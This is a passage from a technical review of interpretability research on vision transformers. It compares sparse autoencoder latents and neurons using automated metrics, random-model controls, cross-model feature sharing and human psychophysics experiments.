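Chiaburu and colleagues then trained 27 SAEs across three designs, three vision models (DINOv2, a standard ViT and SigLIP) and three datasets. All explained between 89 and 99 per cent of the variance, but their average explanation scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Most of the measures were at best moderately correlated. Of the three pairs with a correlation stronger than 0.6, two had the opposite sign from the one expected. For example, under the linear representation hypothesis, sparse activations should go with directions that barely overlap, but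 the sparser SAEs had more overlap.

The mismatch between reconstruction and readability is unsurprising. The lack of correlation between the explanation score and the monosemanticity score is more troubling, because both are meant to measure how interpretable a latent is. They may be uncorrelated because the first measures how well a description predicts a latent's activations, while the second measures how similar the activating images are. For example, a latent for water fires on pictures of ducks, harbours and swimming pools. "Water" predicts its activations well, but the pictures as a whole have little in common.

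The low scores may have other causes. On every patch, the standard SAEs activated about half of their latents, which is hardly sparse, and the top-k SAEs activated about a fifth. Each square of the grid covers 16 of DINOv2's patches, so the captions can't describe a latent that responds to a small corner or a thin edge. Captions also leave out visual details that have no common name.

The monosemanticity score also depends on which model is used to compare the images. It is higher with CLIP, which Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute to CLIP giving even unrelated images an average similarity of 0.52. They propose comparing images by the SAE latents that each image activates, which requires no outside model. But this evaluates the SAE using its own output. A latent for red that fires on cars, apples and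 curtains has one meaning, but it would score badly because those images have few other latents in common.

### Latents against annotated concepts

Human-made labels avoid some of these problems. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 vectors for two photo collections, one with detailed annotations of birds and one with labels for everyday objects. For each annotated concept, they looked for a group of up to three latents in which at least one fires when the concept is present and none fires when it is absent.

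Suppose 10 of 100 birds have striped bellies. One latent fires for six of them and no other birds, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75. If a second latent fires only for three of the remaining striped birds, the pair has a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95. Groups of latents consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did, so SAEs often spread one human concept over several latents.

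A latent can match "striped belly" only because striped birds tend to live in reeds. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They discarded the edits that failed. The latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

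$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} ,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether any of the matched latents is active. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 60 per cent of the pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in 50 per cent, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2.

The researchers change the picture, and the latent responds only if the change affects the ViT's activations and the SAE's encoder detects it. This avoids a weakness of experiments that edit latents directly, where changing almost any direction has some effect on the output.

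Klotz and colleagues tested every measure on trained SAEs, an SAE with random weights, and random activations. Their score for edited pictures was almost zero for both random controls, and their matching score was clearly lower than for the trained SAEs. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, hardly changed. A measure of how well an SAE preserves the similarities between images was higher for the random SAE than for the trained ones. This may explain some of the disagreement Chiaburu and colleagues found, since a measure that can't distinguish a trained SAE from a random one is unlikely to agree with one that can.

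Larger SAEs were not always better. With top-k SAEs on CLIP's vectors for birds, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited pictures peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. More latents make accidental matches more likely, so Klotz and colleagues subtract a random SAE's matching score. They recommend SAEs of moderate size.

Every SAE also scored well below probes trained on the same vectors with the annotations as labels. CLIP's vectors therefore contain information about these concepts that the SAEs did not isolate in one latent or a small group of latents. That information could be mixed in a way that no sparse code would separate, or a better SAE might recover it. However, the trained SAEs had to beat only an SAE with entirely random weights. The soft-frozen decoder was much harder to beat on language models, and evaluating it on the edited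 bird pictures would be a stricter test of whether the latents reflect what the ViT has learned.

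## Whether training creates the features

If ordinary training produces readable features, untrained networks should lack them, more should appear during training, and models trained on different objectives should have features that differ in ways the objectives explain. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE but left the model unchanged. To find out what the model's training contributes, researchers have to randomise the model and train the SAE normally.

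### SAEs on untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of the latent, then used it to judge whether marked words in new examples activated that latent. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest.

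The simplest explanation is that a random model gives each word a fixed random vector. An SAE can then learn a latent for the word "the", and the description "the word 'the'" will predict its activations very well. In another control that fits this explanation, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but drew a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, and the scores fell to about chance.

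More generally, a random layer can pass on sparse structure that is already in the data. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, only a few entries of $z$ are active, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

An untrained layer changes the features' directions but not which few are active in each picture. In the earlier example, fur, wheels and lettering had the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A layer that turns $(a, b)$ into $(2a + b,\, b)$ moves them to (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87, −0.87). Pictures with only one of the three features still fall along three separate lines, so an SAE can still find the features in the untrained layer's output.

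Random networks may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network and found that SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

They recommend that researchers routinely compare trained models with random ones, and that they measure how abstract a latent is. As a first attempt, they used the entropy of the words that activate it,

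$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is word $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on "dog", "puppy", "hound" and "terrier" has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. It can't be the only measure, though, because it was also high when every word had a new random vector, and those latents had no meaning that anyone could describe. An abstract latent needs both high entropy and a description that predicts when it fires.

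### The missing control for vision transformers

There seems to be no published comparison of SAEs on trained and untrained ViTs. The result could differ from the one for Pythia, a language model, because image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary. Two patches of grass almost never contain exactly the same 768 numbers, so an SAE can't succeed just by memorising repeated vectors.

An untrained ViT would probably yield some readable latents. Its first step is a linear map, which gives similar patches similar vectors, and photographs already have sparse structure. Heap and colleagues cite 1990s work by Olshausen and Field, who explained the responses of cells in the visual cortex as a sparse code for natural images. Latents for colours and edges would therefore be unsurprising in a random ViT, so finding them in a trained one is weak evidence of learning. A latent for the foreheads of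 very different animals is better evidence, because the patches that activate it are much less alike in their pixels.

The closest control on vision models compares neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are hidden MLP neurons that respond alike in separately trained models. Untrained vision networks had few such pairs, and the number did not systematically increase with network size. This doesn't contradict the result for Pythia. Two random networks may both preserve the difference between red and green, but each spreads it differently over its neurons. An SAE might then find a latent for red in both networks even though no two neurons match.

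In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, keeping the trained model and removing the structure from its input. They gave a CLIP model 1.3 million images of random noise and trained an SAE on each layer's activations. They used ImageNet photographs to see what the latents responded to. They counted a latent as interpretable if the labels of the 16 images that activated it most had an average similarity of at least 0.75, measured by CLIP's text network. A large share of the latents passed, and some also passed a harder test, in which adding the latent's direction to 32 unrelated pictures had to change CLIP's answer to the latent's label every time.

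The SAE was trained on noise images that contained no dogs or cars, so these categories must come from CLIP's weights, not from the training images. But even random directions in CLIP pick out some coherent groups of images, so the 0.75 threshold means little without knowing how random directions score. The steering test is more convincing, because a random direction is unlikely to push 32 different pictures towards the label that its top images share.

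This result is compatible with the near-chance scores that Heap and colleagues got from a trained model with random word vectors, because the two studies tested their latents on different inputs. Heap and colleagues also used random vectors when they tested the latents, so no description of the text could predict the activations. Suresh and colleagues tested theirs on real photographs.

### Features over 300 epochs

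In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked a ViT's features during training. They trained ViT-Tiny, which has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 192 numbers, on ImageNet labels for 300 epochs (passes through the data). At each checkpoint they studied, they trained a separate SAE with 960 latents on the class token at each layer.

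To track a latent, they checked whether the images that activated it most and least kept the same order at other checkpoints and layers. They measured this in two ways and used the higher score. One applied the original SAE to the new activations, which can fail if the network has rotated its representation. The other used the best-matching latent in the SAE trained on the new activations, which can fail if that SAE didn't learn the feature.

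The table shows how many latents responded mainly to one ImageNet class or to a small group of related classes. A latent counts as responding mainly to one class if every other class activated it less than half as strongly.

| Epoch | Active latents | One class | Group of related classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 (8%) | 0 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 (27%) | 22 |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 (31%) | 35 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 (33%) | 42 |

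Features for particular classes therefore appear during training, as predicted, but this is the least surprising case because the model was trained to tell these classes apart. Readable features for things the model wasn't trained to classify, such as wheels or stripes, would be among the other 903 latents at epoch 300. The published counts don't separate these from latents that nobody could interpret. The counts also omit the untrained network, and by the end of epoch 1 the model had already trained on more than a million images.

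Features also moved between layers. Järve and colleagues measured a feature's drift as

$$D = \sum_\ell \ell\,Q_{\text{end},\ell} - \sum_\ell \ell\,Q_{\text{start},\ell} ,$$

where $Q_{\text{start},\ell}$ and $Q_{\text{end},\ell}$ are the shares of the feature found at layer $\ell$ near the start and end of the period when it was active. If a stripe feature is at first equally detectable in layers 6, 7 and 8, its centre is layer 7. If it is later equally detectable in layers 4 and 5, its centre is 4.5 and its drift is −2.5.

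The average drift was never much larger than that for any layer at any checkpoint. At any point, at most about 4 per cent of features had moved more than one layer towards the output. Movement towards the input was more common, especially early in training. Deep layers settled sooner and more completely than shallow ones. The broad pattern was similar on a smaller dataset with ten categories. Perhaps the early layers gradually learn to compute things that at first only the later layers could, but the study doesn't test this.

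All of this evidence comes from one training run per dataset, with the model trained only to predict labels. Some features that seem to vanish may still be in the network, since SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features.

In language models, the number of features that two models share can rise and fall during training. Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Two models with 410 million parameters had 106 matching neurons before training, 9,770 after 1,000 steps, 3,787 after 10,000 and 5,178 at the end. The early peak may occur because both models first learn the same simple patterns and then specialise in different ways. There is no equivalent count for ViTs.

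### What captions add

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* showed that SAEs find readable latents in ViTs trained on labels, on captions and on images alone, so no single objective is necessary for such latents. But the objective seems to affect which features a model has.

Stevens and colleagues compared SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement tile pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 latent they found also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its top images in ImageNet were of lamps. Another CLIP latent responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, different latents responded to different visual details of these pictures, such as crumpled metal, and none covered them all.

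Stevens and colleagues suggest that captions explain the difference between CLIP and DINOv2. A news photograph and a cartoon may have few shapes or colours in common, but both can have "crash" in their captions. CLIP learns to match images to captions, so if two captions have similar vectors, the vectors of their images must both have a large component in roughly the same direction. DINOv2's training has no such requirement for the photograph and the cartoon, because they are never two views of the same image.

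This explanation is plausible and fits the CLIP neurons for music and death that Ghiasi and colleagues found, but the evidence for it is thin. Stevens and colleagues inspected chosen examples by hand and did not count how many abstract latents each model has. Not finding a Brazil latent in one SAE doesn't prove that DINOv2 lacks the feature, since another SAE might find it. The two models also differ in their training images as well as their objectives. Training a model with each objective on the same images would separate these two causes.

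Vision transformers can learn some general concepts without captions. DINOv2, which is trained on images alone, has latents that cover all of ImageNet's sharks and rays, or all its woodwind instruments. Members of those groups look alike, whereas a Brazilian flag and a Brazilian pavement are related only by country. Captions may matter most for concepts whose examples people connect by knowledge instead of appearance.

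### Features that separately trained models share

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and its own decoder directions $D^{(i)}$, but all three use the same 6,144 latents. At each step, the SAE encodes the activations $A^{(i)}$ of one randomly chosen model and uses the resulting code to reconstruct all three:

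$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F .$$

If a latent fires for dog faces in DINOv2, for example, it has to help predict SigLIP's activations for the same patches.

To measure sharing, Thasarathan and colleagues took each model's share of a latent's total firings, $p_i$, and computed

$$\text{firing entropy} = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i .$$

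The score is 1 if the latent fires equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1, and a second cluster scored around 0.6. The shared latents included ones for colours, curves, bolts and dog faces.

Latents that fire equally often in each model may still fire on different things. On average, only 27 per cent of a latent's firings in DINOv2 coincided with firings in both other models, compared with 33 per cent for the label-trained ViT and 34 per cent for SigLIP. The joint training also rewards sharing, so some of the sharing may come from the SAE. To check this, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each model separately. Between 23 and 38 per cent of the universal directions had a counterpart in these SAEs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while random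 directions had none. Some sharing therefore appears without joint training, but most of the universal latents had no close counterpart.

Some latents fired in only one model. DINOv2 had its own latents for lines converging on a vanishing point, for tilted views and for the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these to its training on different views and hidden patches, which should reward a model for representing the layout of a scene. SigLIP, which was trained on captions, had latents that fired both for a thing and for text naming it. These are again selected examples, but they differ in the direction we would expect from the models' training objectives.

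Rosetta neurons avoid the problem of joint training because finding them doesn't require an SAE. The method comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which matched units in an image generator with units in other vision models. Dravid and colleagues ran the same images through two models and calculated the correlation between every pair of hidden neurons across all image positions. Two neurons match if each is the one most strongly correlated with the other. They compared image generators with OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

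The number of matches grew with the number of neurons $N$ roughly as $N^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matching share falls by more than half. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited number of neurons. They assume that the feature of rank $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and let $s_r$ stand for how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network then solves

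$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N .$$

Because of the logarithm, a little isolation helps a badly mixed feature more than it helps a clean one. At the optimum, the marginal benefit of isolation must be equal for every feature that gets any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is constant. This gives $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ for features up to some rank $r_0$, and zero for the rest. These values sum to the budget $\kappa N$, which grows like $r_0^\beta$, so the number of isolated features grows like $N^{1/\beta}$. Larger networks isolate more features, and isolate the important ones better, but an increasing share of their neurons carries mixtures.

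To test this, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each of a sample of neurons and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, as model size increased, GPT-5.4 answered yes for a larger share of matching neurons and a smaller share of other neurons. This is direct evidence about hidden neurons in ViTs, and it suggests that both sides of the dispute over neurons are partly right. But GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. When it had to predict which new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could also mistake an unfamiliar shape shared by the images for a mixture of features, as people may have done with the cat and car neuron.

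DINOv3 was an exception, as its matches did not rise steadily as the models grew. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is Gram anchoring, an extra training constraint that keeps the similarities between an image's patch vectors close to those in an earlier checkpoint. If so, shared neurons depend on the details of training as well as on the images.

### The world or the training data

Two models might both have a feature for dog faces because dog faces look alike, so representing them would help any model trained on enough photographs. They might also have it because both trained on the many pictures of dogs that people post online.

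Models with very different objectives share features, so the objective alone is unlikely to be responsible. But the features could still reflect either the world itself or the kind of data used, because all these models trained on large collections of ordinary photographs. The images used for the comparisons have the same limitation. Thasarathan and colleagues used ImageNet, and Dravid and colleagues mostly used pictures generated from ImageNet's class names, so neither group could test whether models share features for things that ImageNet rarely shows. The capacity argument doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that the models trained on comparable data and therefore rank features in much the same order.

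At the end of training, the two Pythia models with 410 million parameters shared only about 5 per cent of their neurons, although they had the same data, objective and architecture. The models may have more in common than this, since the same feature can occupy one neuron in one model and several in the other.

Which explanation is more convincing probably depends on the kind of feature. The first explanation is more convincing for edges and curves, which occur in almost any collection of images because the world is full of objects with boundaries. A Brazil feature depends on people having connected a flag with a beach, and on captions that record the connection. If CLIP and SigLIP both had a Brazil feature, similar captions would be the more likely reason.

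A direct test would vary the training data while keeping the architecture and objective fixed. Researchers could train two ViTs on street scenes and two on underwater photographs, then compare all four on images of both kinds. If a feature appeared in models trained on different collections, it would be hard to attribute to shared data, while features shared only by models trained on the same collection would show how much the choice of photographs matters. Neither the work on Rosetta neurons nor the work on universal SAEs includes such an experiment.

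## Whether people can understand the features

A feature can recur across models and still mean nothing to a person. Automatic scores can't settle whether people understand a feature, since Chiaburu and colleagues found that these scores conflict. Researchers have therefore tested people directly with psychophysics, which uses their responses to controlled images to measure what they perceive.

### Choosing between two pictures

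*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine vision models, two of them ViTs. On each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new pictures activated it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 84 randomly chosen units from each model. In the ViTs, these units came from the MLP blocks.

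The models had between 6.8 and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. The results did not show that larger models have units that are easier to understand, although having more units might reduce a model's need for superposition. People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not significant. The ViT and ConvNeXt scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study.

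GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata's figure of 99 per cent readable neurons covers only the last layer. ConvNeXt scored low on units from many layers, which is a reason not to extend that figure to whole networks.

A score of 80 per cent also overstates how well people understand a unit, because the two new pictures came from the extremes of its activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two convolutional networks with less extreme pictures, accuracy fell sharply, even when the stronger picture still activated the unit more than about 99 per cent of images did. People had learned to recognise the pictures that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it responds to others.

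### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test. For each new picture $q$, they computed its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, $\Delta(q)$. The estimated probability of a right answer is

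$$p = \sigma\big(k\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $q^+$ is the picture that activates the unit more, $q^-$ is the other one, and $k$ is a constant fitted to a small sample of human results. If $q^+$ has similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 to the two sets, and $q^-$ has 0.3 and 0.4, then $\Delta$ is 0.3 for the first and −0.1 for the second. The difference is positive, so the method favours the right answer.

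The method's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's average scores for models and 0.80 with their scores for single units. The second figure is about as high as it could be, given the noise in the human data. The researchers also used the method to pick the easiest and hardest units to understand in two networks before testing people on them, and the human results matched the predictions.

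They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Similarly, during a single training run of ResNet-50, the score jumped in the first epoch and then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

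In a first, exploratory test, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not systematically improve the automated score. Experiments with people gave a different result. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested 481 participants in three experiments on two convolutional networks. Directions from dictionary methods, which include SAEs, were consistently easier to understand than neurons, especially in deeper layers. One network was also easier to understand than the other, but only when the researchers compared dictionary directions, so comparing neurons alone can hide a real difference between models.

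### Right answers from uninformative examples

Another weakness of the forced-choice test is that participants can choose correctly without knowing what a unit responds to. If the unit's least activating pictures all show corn, for example, they can simply reject the new picture that shows corn. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what activates it. If the least activating pictures didn't help, participants would have been right half the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

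The original study had scored ResNet-50 higher, at 83 per cent against 80. Subtracting each model's own baseline reverses the order.

| Model | Original score | Score with uninformative examples | Difference | Difference as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

The last column shows that the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Suppose people understand a unit on a share $u$ of trials and always answer those correctly, and otherwise do as well as they would with uninformative examples. For ResNet-50, $u + 0.6(1-u) = 0.83$, so $u$ is 57.5 per cent. For ViT-B/32 it is nearly the same, at 56.9 per cent. The control shows that raw scores from this test don't rank models reliably, but it is only weak evidence that the ViT is more interpretable.

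### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong picture. In both, participants see a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature, nine photographs that activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph. In the first task, they click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be. In the second, they describe the feature in a sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

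The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. This is better than showing which patches are active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patches where a CLIP latent fires often differ from the patches that make it fire. One latent seemed to detect open mouths but also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

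To score a click, let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that are no brighter than the average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of average brightness scores 0.5, however large an area the feature covers. Suppose a few bright pixels raise the average above the brightness of 70 per cent of the pixels. A click at the 91st percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.21/0.6 = 0.85, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.35/1.4 = 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this picture would average only 0.40, because most of its pixels are darker than average.

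The descriptions get two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the heatmaps peak, measured with CLIP. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

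### Six vision transformers compared

Colin and colleagues tested two ViTs trained on labels, one Small and one Base, and Base versions of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They trained a top-k SAE on each model's last layer, with 38 latents active per patch. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three latents that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for it. The clicking task therefore had 1,677 trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different latents. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

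| Model | Clicks (localizability, %) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Label-trained ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below the label-trained model of the same size on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The two tasks are very different but rank the models similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between the three scores, so the gap is less likely to come from a quirk of one task. It also doesn't seem to come from unstable SAEs. When Colin and colleagues counted only latents with a close match in a second SAE, no model's click score changed by more than 3.3 points.

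The size of the gap is less certain. Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, kept the label-trained ViT-B first but cut its lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv3 and CLIP also overtook the Small label-trained model. SigLIP and DINOv2 stayed at the bottom, so the evidence that they are harder to understand is stronger than it is for DINOv3 and CLIP.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. People can therefore feel that they understand a feature when they don't. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* asked 16 outside raters whether a feature was interpretable ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No"), which recorded their impression without testing it. The paper's comparison of latents with neurons may well be right, since the same raters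 judged both, but the share of "Yes" answers probably overstates how many features people understand. Researchers also rely on an untested impression when they name a DINOv2 latent after looking at its top images.

### Focused features and broad categories

What best predicted a model's scores was the locality of its features, meaning how far each one concentrates on a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, it is

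$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1} .$$

If 4 of 100 pixels have brightness 1 and the rest are black, then $\lVert x \rVert_1 = 4$ and $\lVert x \rVert_2 = 2$, so $H$ = (10 − 2)/9 = 0.89. With 25 bright pixels, $H$ is 0.56, and with all 100 it is 0. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with clicks, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

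A plausible reason is that people can see where to look when the bright area is small, but when it is diffuse they have to guess what large parts of nine pictures have in common. However, the index ignores position, so four bright pixels in the four corners score the same as four in a cluster. Colin and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps compress, which partly reflects whether the bright pixels form groups. Compressibility correlated positively with all three measures, but the correlation was significant only for agreement.

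The 2023 study tested a similar idea on individual units in convolutional networks, and neither the local contrast of a unit's activations nor their sparseness reliably predicted how well people understood the unit. Locality might matter for SAE latents in ViTs but not for convolutional units, or the six models might differ in some other way that affects both locality and understanding. Comparing focused and diffuse latents within one model would help separate these explanations, because the architecture and training would be the same.

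The other predictor was agreement with people about broad categories. In an odd-one-out task, people choose which of three pictures is least like the other two. The choice depends on broad categories such as "animal" when the pictures show a buffalo, a spider and some grass, but on fine visual detail when they show three butterflies. A model's choice comes from the similarities between its vectors for the pictures. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, an extended abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, gives each model's scores.

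| Model | Clicks (%) | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement on fine detail | Agreement on broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained ViT-B | 86.0 | 78.9% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| Label-trained ViT-S | 80.3 | 78.2% | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2% | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0% | 85.1% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 41.9% |

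Agreement on broad categories had a correlation of 0.84 with clicks, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. But that significance depends on using the exact scores. If we use only the models' ranks in the table, the correlation is 0.77, which is below the roughly 0.89 needed for significance with six models. A second set of human judgments about broad categories gave correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, which were not significant. Agreement on fine detail did not predict the scores, and neither did whether a model relied on the same parts of a picture as people do.

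### Whether capable models are harder to understand

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance at classifying images, segmenting them or grouping patches into objects. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

Six models are too few to support this. The correlation between clicks and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which could easily be chance with so few models. Zimmermann and colleagues found almost the same correlation across 835 models, where it is clear evidence of a negative relation. Plausibility and segmentation accuracy correlated at −0.77, nearly as strong as some of the correlations that Colin and colleagues treat as real. Their data are therefore compatible with either no relation or a substantial trade-off.

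Changing a model experimentally is more informative than comparing existing models. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) gave 119 people the clicking task, using DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned to match human judgments of visual similarity. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's click score from 71.2 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 78.1 for DINOv3, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 84 to 77 per cent. It also made the features more local and, in the researchers' view, less visually rich.

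The judgments used for fine-tuning concerned fine detail, and agreement with people on fine detail did not predict the scores of the six models. This does not necessarily conflict with the gain from fine-tuning. The six models' agreement ranged only from 83.5 to 87.8 per cent, which left little variation to learn from, while fine-tuning raised DINOv2's agreement from 86.8 to 95.5 per cent. Fine-tuning may instead have helped mainly by making the features more local. In this case, the gain came with a loss of accuracy.

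DINOv3 is a possible exception to the trade-off. It classifies images as well as DINOv2 and has a higher click score, which Colin and colleagues attribute to training that promotes local features through Gram anchoring. But the two models also differ in data and scale, and the difference between their click scores was not significant in the fine-tuning study.

### An advantage for models trained on ImageNet labels

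The choice of features may have favoured the label-trained models. The photographs and the SAEs' training data both came from ImageNet, and the selected latents were those that mattered most for telling ImageNet's classes apart. A network trained on labels has to make those classes easy to separate in the last layer before its classifier, so its most important latents there may well correspond to a class or a distinctive part of one. CLIP and DINOv2 were not trained on these labels, so a classifier trained on top of them has to use whatever features they already have.

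The study examined only the last layer, so it can't show whether the gap exists in earlier layers. Testing middle layers, or using photographs and categories that none of the models had as labels, would show how much of the label-trained models' lead comes from this advantage. Almost all the models were the same size, and the gap might be different in larger ones.

The clicking task may have a problem similar to the corn problem. Latents that matter for identifying an object will often lie on that object, so a participant could ignore the examples, click on the most prominent thing in the photograph and still do well. This strategy would work best for models whose features lie on the main object most often. Colin and colleagues don't report testing the new tasks with uninformative examples, so we don't know how much this strategy contributes to the scores.

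### Superhuman features

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models perform so well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which help with the task but aren't easy for people to understand. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. For example, a combination of faint textures across a whole picture might reliably identify a species without resembling anything people notice.

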